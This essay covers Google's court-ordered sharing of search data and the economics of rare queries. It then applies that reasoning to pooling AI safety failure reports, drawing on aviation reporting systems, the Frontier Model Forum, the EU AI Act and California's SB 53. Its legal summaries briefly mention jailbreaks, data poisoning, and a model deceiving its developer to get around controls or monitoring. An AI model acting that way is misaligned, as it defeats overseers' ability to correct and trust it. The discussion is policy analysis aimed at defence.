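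Clicks are also worse labels than expert judgments. People mostly click what is near the top, so a page that ranks highly gets more clicks and tends to stay there. They also click before reading the page, and *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) points out that an irrelevant page with an attractive title still gets clicked. An engine can correct for the effect of position by shuffling the results for a small share of its users, which makes the ranking somewhat worse for them.

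Any search engine soon has enough clicks for a common query such as "Facebook". Suppose 30% of people click a certain result. After 100,000 searches, the measured click rate will typically be off by about 0.14 percentage points. Nine times as many searches would reduce the error to 0.05 points, but that improvement would hardly ever change the ranking. For a rare query with only ten searches, the measured rate is typically off by 14 points, and nine times as many searches would reduce the error to 5 points.

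Many queries are searched fewer than ten times. *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011) covers a week of queries about recent topics on a commercial search engine. More than half of the distinct queries appeared only once, and 92.4% appeared no more than ten times.

### What the court found

In September 2025, Mehta repeated the figures from the 2024 ruling in his decision on remedies, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of its main ranking systems used 13 months of clicks and queries, as much data as Microsoft's Bing would collect in 17.5 years.

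Michael Whinston, an economist for the plaintiffs, compared 3.7 million distinct phrases that people had searched for on Google or Bing in one week. According to a court filing by the plaintiffs, reposted as *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, 93% of the phrases were searched only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and 2.2% on both. On phones, 98.4% were searched only on Google.

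The 93% overstates the gap for users, because a phrase that one person typed counts as much as "Facebook". About half of all searches used phrases that only Google saw. Some of those phrases were misspellings or reorderings of common ones, which a good engine can recognise. Still, a Google document put rare queries at about a third of all searches and 90% of distinct queries.

Rare queries mattered to the ruling because they are part of a self-reinforcing cycle. A search engine with few users receives few rare queries, so it answers them badly. People who can't find something they know exists lose trust in the engine and leave, so it receives even fewer rare queries. Executives from Bing and DuckDuckGo testified that their engines struggled with queries they had seldom or never received. Witnesses also described an "80–20 problem", in which a new company can fairly soon build an index of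 web pages that answers 80% of queries, but the other 20% need obscure pages that the company may not know exist.

The court did not measure how much of Google's advantage came from the illegal contracts, and held that the law didn't require it to. Its findings are good evidence that the loop exists, but they don't show how strong it is.

### What Google has to share

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. Mehta refused both but ordered Google to share some of its data. The table combines his reasoning from September with the terms of the *Final Judgment* (2025), which the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued on 5 December.

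| Data | Decision | Terms or main reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of pages in the web index, with duplicates, crawl dates, spam scores and device type | Share | One snapshot for each rival |
| Queries, clicks and other user behaviour behind Glue, a record of how people use the results page | Share | At least twice |
| User data for training RankEmbed, an AI ranking model | Share | At least twice |
| Scores from Google's paid human raters | Keep | The plaintiffs conceded this |
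| Page quality and popularity scores | Keep | Quality comes mostly from other sources, and the evidence on popularity was thin |
| Knowledge Graph, a database of facts | Keep | Doesn't come directly from user data |
| Training data for Google's generative AI models | Keep | No proof that search data gave them an advantage |
| Advertising data | Keep | Request too broad, benefit unproven |

Google must therefore share the free labels it gets from users, but not the ones it pays people to produce.

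To qualify, a rival must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to compete. In its second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the judgment, the US District Court for the District of Columbia also accepted Google's request for yearly recertification. Both search companies and developers of AI chatbots can qualify. Qualified rivals may use the data only to serve users through search, search advertising or generative AI products, and can't pass it on without permission.

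Google must supply the data at marginal cost, which is the extra cost of providing it to one more company. That price excludes what Google spent attracting the users who produced the data. Mehta chose marginal cost partly because nobody sells such data, so there was no market price to copy, and partly because he thought judges were poorly equipped to invent one.

Google objected that sharing would discourage innovation, both by Google and by rivals who could rely on its work. Mehta took this seriously enough to limit the index data to one snapshot and to plan a cap on releases of user data. But he doubted that Google would stop improving its main source of revenue while competing to develop AI.

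### Privacy rules remove the rare queries

Rare queries would help rivals most, but they are the hardest to share safely. If someone in a small town searches for a rare health condition, the query may identify them even without a name. One common safeguard, *k-anonymity*, releases a record only if at least *k* people have the same one. If *k* is 50, a phrase that only ten people searched for is left out. A privacy expert testified that when Google shared search data under European rules, its filters removed 99% of queries.

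The same expert thought Google could share useful data safely, for example by grouping queries with the same meaning or adding random noise. The plaintiffs will choose the safeguards with help from a five-person Technical Committee, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. If the safeguards resemble the European filters, rivals will mostly get data about queries they can already answer.

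The judgment also gives rivals a more direct way to answer rare queries. They can buy Google's search results for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year, and for a smaller share over the following years of the five-year term. They choose which queries to send, so if hard queries are about 20% of the total, a rival could at first send all of them. But Google may forbid rivals from copying the results into their own indexes, so this helps them serve users now without closing the gap in data.

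### Appeals and compliance

Both sides appealed. In July 2026, the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states argued that Google would otherwise use the proceeds of past violations to buy future defaults (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it won by competing on merit (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so the appeal was still undecided at the start of that month.

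The two sides also disagree about how to carry out the judgment. Google has told the district court that the enforcers' proposals go beyond the court's order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). KGI's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), a report from Georgetown University, recommended frequent releases with detailed information about each query, and regular reports from Google on volumes and delays.

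Some critics think the remedy was too weak from the start. KGI's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that it still allows the central problem, Google's payments for defaults. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, makes a similar complaint about this case and a separate one on advertising technology. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both.

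### How much more data helps

Several economic studies suggest that extra data soon stops helping. In 2017, Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied search engines that changed how long they kept their logs, such as Yahoo, which cut the period from 13 months to three. They found little evidence that the changes made search results less accurate. However, their study tested the value of old data, and a rival with few users also lacks new data.

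Hunt Allcott and colleagues made the most direct estimate for Google and Bing, in a study that the District Court discusses. They estimated that if Bing had Google's data on rare queries, the share of its desktop results that people click would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. In a more speculative calculation, they found that this would change Bing's market share by only about 1%. Google's share fell significantly when they instead modelled Bing as the default in desktop browsers, so on these estimates, defaults protect Google much more than data does.

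Mehta thought the estimate for data might be too low for phones. Bing's results are nearly as good as Google's on desktop computers but much worse on mobile, where Bing had 1.3% of queries.

Other evidence points to larger gains on rare queries. Tobias Klein and colleagues kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much user data it had. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and the overall difference in quality came from less popular queries. The Allcott study is compatible with this. More than 38.7% of Bing's queries were for phrases that people searched for fewer than 100 times in a year. If all of the improvement came from those queries, their click rate would rise by about 3.4 points, compared with 1.3 points overall.

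A larger search engine can keep its lead even when returns diminish quickly for each query, because there is always another, rarer query. The table compares a small engine with one that has nine times its traffic, assuming searches arrive independently.

| Average searches per year on the small engine | Chance the small engine has seen the phrase within a year | Chance the large engine has |
|---|---|---|
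| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 59% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% |

The advantage of seeing rare phrases depends on how much of all traffic they make up. Suppose there are a billion phrases, the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If an engine needs a certain number of searches to answer a phrase well, each tenfold increase in its data lets it answer about another 11% of all traffic well. The first tenfold increase might take a few days and a later one several years, so returns to each extra search fall steeply. But an engine with nine times as much data as a rival can still answer about 10% more of all traffic well, until the larger engine has learned nearly every phrase.

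New queries also keep appearing, and old ones change meaning. People who search for "us open" want golf in June and tennis in September. Even if a rival receives Google's data twice, it will fall behind again on such queries unless it attracts enough users of its own.

Better algorithms can replace some of the data. Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, yet it gave better results and helped particularly with rare queries. RankEmbed can apply what it learned from one phrase to another with a similar meaning, so having seen the exact phrase is less of an advantage. It still learns from users' clicks, however.

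### From queries to safety feedback

This evidence is about search results, so applying it to AI safety is an inference. Like search engines, AI developers learn from use, for instance when people correct an answer or reject an agent's plan, and a developer with more users sees more kinds of rare failure.

Suppose one developer's system handles 900 million messages a day and another's handles 100 million. If one message in 10,000 is a rare case, the larger developer receives 90,000 rare cases a day and the smaller one receives 10,000. If each has clinicians who can judge 500 a day, both have far more cases than they can label, and the larger developer gains little from its extra traffic. If one message in a billion is a rare case, the larger developer could collect 116 examples in about four months, while the smaller one would need more than three years. Traffic would therefore matter most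 for the rarest failures, provided the developer can recognise them.

The first big difference between search and AI oversight is who can supply the labels. A person searching for a restaurant knows whether a result was useful, but someone in a mental health crisis may approve of a harmful answer. Safety labels therefore often need experts, and smaller developers can hire them too, often through the same data vendors that larger developers use.

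A rival's failures may also be less useful to a developer than its queries. A web page that answers a question well does so whichever search engine finds it, but one model may give a harmful answer that another never would. The situation that provoked the failure is easier to reuse, because the developer can put it to its own model and have people judge the new answer.

If synthetic examples like those from Redwood's contractors cover the known dangers well enough, a developer with many users would keep an advantage mainly in finding dangers nobody has imagined.

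The court's findings on generative AI give reason not to assume this advantage is large. Google considered training its basic Gemini models on search clicks and decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Its Gemini app had no distinct lead over other chatbots in factual accuracy, despite Google's search data. The court didn't examine safety, where rare failures matter much more than they do in an average accuracy score.

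## Pooling reports of rare failures: aviation and AI

Airlines have voluntarily pooled records of their rare failures since 2007, unlike Google, which shares its search data because a court ordered it to. Several large AI developers agreed to a narrower pooling arrangement in 2025.

### The saving from searching once

Collecting 120 rare examples at an R of 100,000 costs $53,333 by the human-time formula from the Atari experiment. Five firms that each search for the same kind of failure spend $266,667 in total, but they would spend only $53,333 if one of them searched and gave copies to the other four.

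Copying works because data is *nonrival*, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue that society may therefore gain when many firms use the same data, even after allowing for privacy. They model data that improves a product, such as training data for machine learning, but not data that helps a firm make a decision. So their argument applies more directly to labels that train a model than to labels that help a developer decide whether to release it.

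Firms hoard data partly because sharing it may help a rival build a better product and take their customers. Privacy and the risk of lawsuits also discourage sharing, as they do with road recordings, and records of failures may reveal how a firm's system works. In the example, the firm that searches takes all these risks, while the other four save $213,333.

Sharing examples solves part of the problem. If each of the five firms finds 24 examples and shares them, each spends $10,667 and gets all 120. But a firm that contributes nothing saves its $10,667 and still gets the other 96, so a pool has good reason to admit only contributors. Even then, members can't easily tell whether another member is holding back its worst failures.

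Jones and Tonetti favour giving consumers the rights to their data so they can sell it to many firms. This approach seems less promising for rare failures, because the person in a rare conversation seldom knows it is rare.

### Paying reporters with protection

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

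The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 by offering leniency to people who reported such incidents. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes how pilots and others distrusted the offer because the agency collecting the reports could also punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still funds it.

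The programme pays reporters in protection instead of money. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rule. The FAA can't use a report to punish anyone for the mistake it describes. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it may still record a violation, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified or incompetent
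- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter and sends it back without keeping a copy, which makes that proof possible without a list of names. However, it leaves the names on reports of crimes, which it passes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and on reports of accidents, which it passes to accident investigators and the FAA.

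Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $40,000 in pay, and there is a 5% chance that the FAA will hear about the mistake from someone else. Filing a report, which protects the pilot from the suspension, is then worth $2,000. If the chance is 0.1%, it is worth $40, and if the pilot only saw a hazard and broke no rule, it is worth nothing. The protection therefore gives people the most reason to report mistakes that others have probably noticed. Reports that it doesn't motivate depend on goodwill.

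Many people seem willing to file reports out of goodwill. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If a report describes a serious hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a painted "X".

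NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. If two analysts each spend ten minutes on a report, screening takes about 94 hours of work per alert. ASRS can sustain this partly because the people who file the reports have already found the incidents, without pay.

### What the reports leave out

NASA doesn't check whether ASRS reports are accurate. The FAA warns that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, and that many people who could report an incident never do. It advises against using ASRS to measure trends or how common something is. NASA also enters less than 20% of the reports in the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

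A recent accident shows how large the gap can be. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the report of the National Transportation Safety Board, compares several records of earlier close calls between airliners and helicopters there:

| Record | Period | Events per year |
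|---|---|---|
| Public ASRS database | 1988–2024 | 0.9 |
| Pilots' reports to their own airlines | 2020–2024 | 18 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 26 |
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 4,700 |

Most of the 4,700 were probably not dangerous, because pilots are allowed to fly that close if they can see the other aircraft. The 26 are more worrying, and amount to about one in 11,000 airline take-offs and landings, so R is about the same as for signs of psychosis or mania in OpenAI's messages.

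Pilots and controllers also face pressures that protection from the regulator doesn't remove. A former quality-control specialist at the airport's tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad".

But the written reports included details that radar didn't capture. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, a pilot told ASRS that a helicopter had been about 300 feet below an airliner that was about to land, and that controllers had given no warning. The pilot suggested better separation between helicopters and airliners. Analysts can use an account like this to decide what to count, then use radar data to measure how often it happens.

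### Who sees the airlines' pooled data

The FAA and the industry had already built a system that could combine the two. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) began in 2007 with only a few airlines, the FAA (2021) told Congress. It now has hundreds of thousands of safety reports, radar data from more than 120 million flights and data recorded on board more than 32 million flights. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the airlines' data and removes identifying details. Smaller operators gain the most. NBAA, a business aviation association, warns that many of them may not produce enough data to understand their own risks.

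Access depends on who is asking:

- *Participating airlines* can request combined results and compare themselves with the total. They can't look through a rival's records.
- *Accident investigators* at the NTSB can ask only about specific US airline accidents. The board that runs ASIAS must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish.
- *FAA safety inspectors* had only limited access in 2013, according to DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013).
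- *The public* can see only those sources that are public anyway, such as the ASRS database.

The radar figure of 4,700 a year comes from 15,214 close encounters that were already in the data before the collision. The chair of the NTSB complained that the FAA "could have used" that data "any time", FlightGlobal reported. Analysts had been monitoring collision risk across the country, but they combined all traffic at each airport, and Reagan National did not stand out. Pilots there received cockpit instructions to avoid another aircraft on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. The danger came from a particular combination of helicopter routes and landing aircraft, which nobody had analyzed separately.

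The airline and the army also lacked information they needed. The airline belonged to ASIAS but couldn't see the radar data on close encounters, and the army didn't take part. Pooling the data therefore helped only with questions that someone with access thought to ask. The NTSB has since urged the FAA to share more and to agree on a simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*.

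The FAA has strengthened confidentiality for another voluntary scheme, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership with industry. An order of 28 October exempts information shared through the Team from most freedom-of-information requests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). It doesn't cover crimes, falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA may still publish anonymous or combined findings. The order will probably encourage companies to report more, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice what the analysts have missed.

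### What AI developers share and report

AI developers have one voluntary scheme for sharing with each other and several legal duties to report to governments. The table shows the three main arrangements as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who receives it | What other developers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, voluntarily | Member firms | Members see what other members choose to share |
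| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office | No right to see reports |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymous summary, due from 2027 |

**The Frontier Model Forum** is a non-profit that AI developers support. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six members in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with training data); attempts to break into or manipulate models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons.

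Frontier Model Forum members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. This could prevent much duplicated searching, especially for the universal jailbreaks that several members pay bounties for. But *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The categories of shared information also suit deliberate attacks better than accidents. A harmful answer to somebody in a mental health crisis might count as a weakness, but it isn't much like the Forum's examples.

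The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" systems, for instance in employment, education or migration, must report these incidents to national authorities, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains.

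The European Commission had expected these reports to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, companies will probably have little to report under it before those dates. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

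The amendments also put the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office will receive the serious-incident reports about these systems. That could make patterns easier to spot than if the reports were split among national authorities, though rival companies still won't see the reports.

**California's SB 53** has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. Three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm: injury or death from tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), harm from a catastrophic risk, and injury or death after a developer loses control of a model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving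 its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Goodwin (2025), the report includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

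### Why these reports won't work like ASRS

United's near miss in 1974 hurt nobody. Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 would usually cover an equivalent AI incident unless the model had deceived its developer. Federal crash reports for driverless cars also exclude near misses. In aviation, reports of near misses are the most useful because they reveal hazards before anyone dies.

TWA's crew needed United's warning within six weeks, but a yearly summary could describe an incident from almost a year earlier. A combined, anonymous summary also can't be used to train or test a model.

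The laws also give developers a different incentive to report from the one ASRS gives pilots. They penalize developers for failing to report, but a developer that does report gets no leniency for the failure itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation under SB 53 (McGuireWoods, 2025) and €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the EU's law (Latham & Watkins). If a developer estimates a 5% chance that California will discover an unreported incident, the expected penalty is at most $50,000. Lawsuits and bad publicity after a report could easily cost more. However, SB 53 protects employee whistleblowers, which raises the chance of discovery.

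The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer legal protections for companies that share information. Its members would benefit, but the history of ASRS supports the argument. That history also suggests limiting protection to inadvertent failures that a company reports promptly, and excluding crimes, deliberate violations and accidents that have already hurt someone.

### The risks of pooling

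A pool puts records of many firms' worst failures in one place. Suppose any data store has a 2% chance of leaking each year. If five firms put their records in a single store run by a third party, all five firms' records have a 2% chance of leaking together. If each firm instead keeps a full copy of the pool, that chance rises to almost 10%. The attack on Mercor exposed several developers to a similar risk, although they had never agreed to pool anything.

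Leaks matter more for AI than for most of aviation. NASA can publish a report of a confusing taxiway marking because it is of little use to a criminal, but attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks directly. Admitting more firms to a pool makes it more useful but also harder to keep secret.

Firms that train on the same cases may also end up with the same blind spots. Whether pooling makes this worse depends on how much each firm keeps searching on its own. If five firms each independently find 40% of the dangerous failures, together they find 92%. Pooling then reduces the share each firm misses from 60% to 8%, and none of the firms would have found that 8% without the pool either.

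Suppose each firm relies on the pool, cuts back its own search and finds only 20%. Together they find 67%. Each firm still knows about more failures than it did alone, but a third of them are unknown to everyone, up from 8%. Real searches overlap, so the pooled totals would be lower, but firms would still be tempted to search less. A pool could counter this by requiring each member to spend a minimum amount on searching, or by paying members for failures that nobody else has reported.

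*Collusion is a further danger.* Firms that meet to discuss failures could also agree to delay an expensive safeguard or hold down labellers' pay. The Forum worked with its members' lawyers to define what the firms may share, which should help. A pool can also protect its members from competition. If six large developers share what they know about rare failures and a newcomer can't join, the newcomer has to pay for every search itself.

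### Third parties, delays and shared tests

A trusted third party can remove names, combine duplicate reports and keep rivals from browsing each other's records. In aviation, NASA does this independently of both the airlines and the regulator, while ASIAS gives participants a large say in who sees the data. The Forum is closer to ASIAS, since its members support it and decide what to share. This arrangement probably makes them more willing to take part, but an organisation that depends on its members is badly placed to expose one that withholds reports.

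Delayed release gives the firm that found a failure time to fix it and some advantage over its rivals. But a report delayed by even 60 days would have come too late for TWA 514. ASRS avoids this problem by sending urgent alerts to the people who can act and adding the anonymous details to its database later. AI developers could similarly warn each other within days that a kind of failure exists, and hold back the exact prompts until most developers have a fix.

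Firms can also share a test without sharing the cases in it. A third party could keep 120 verified rare cases secret, run each developer's model on them and return only a score. Nobody could train on the cases, so the test would stay useful and wouldn't make the models more alike. If a model handled all 120 correctly, the third party could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 2.5% of similar cases.

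A developer can learn from a score that its model has a weakness, but not what to fix. The third party could release half of the cases for training and keep the other 60 for testing, but a perfect score would then only show a failure rate below about 5%. The third party would also see every model's failures, so developers would have to trust it as much as airlines trust MITRE.

The best way to share a failure report depends on how dangerous it would be to describe the failure publicly. If an agent deletes the wrong customer's files because two accounts have similar names, publishing the situation would help every developer and few attackers. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer weapons questions is better handled with a private warning and a secret test.
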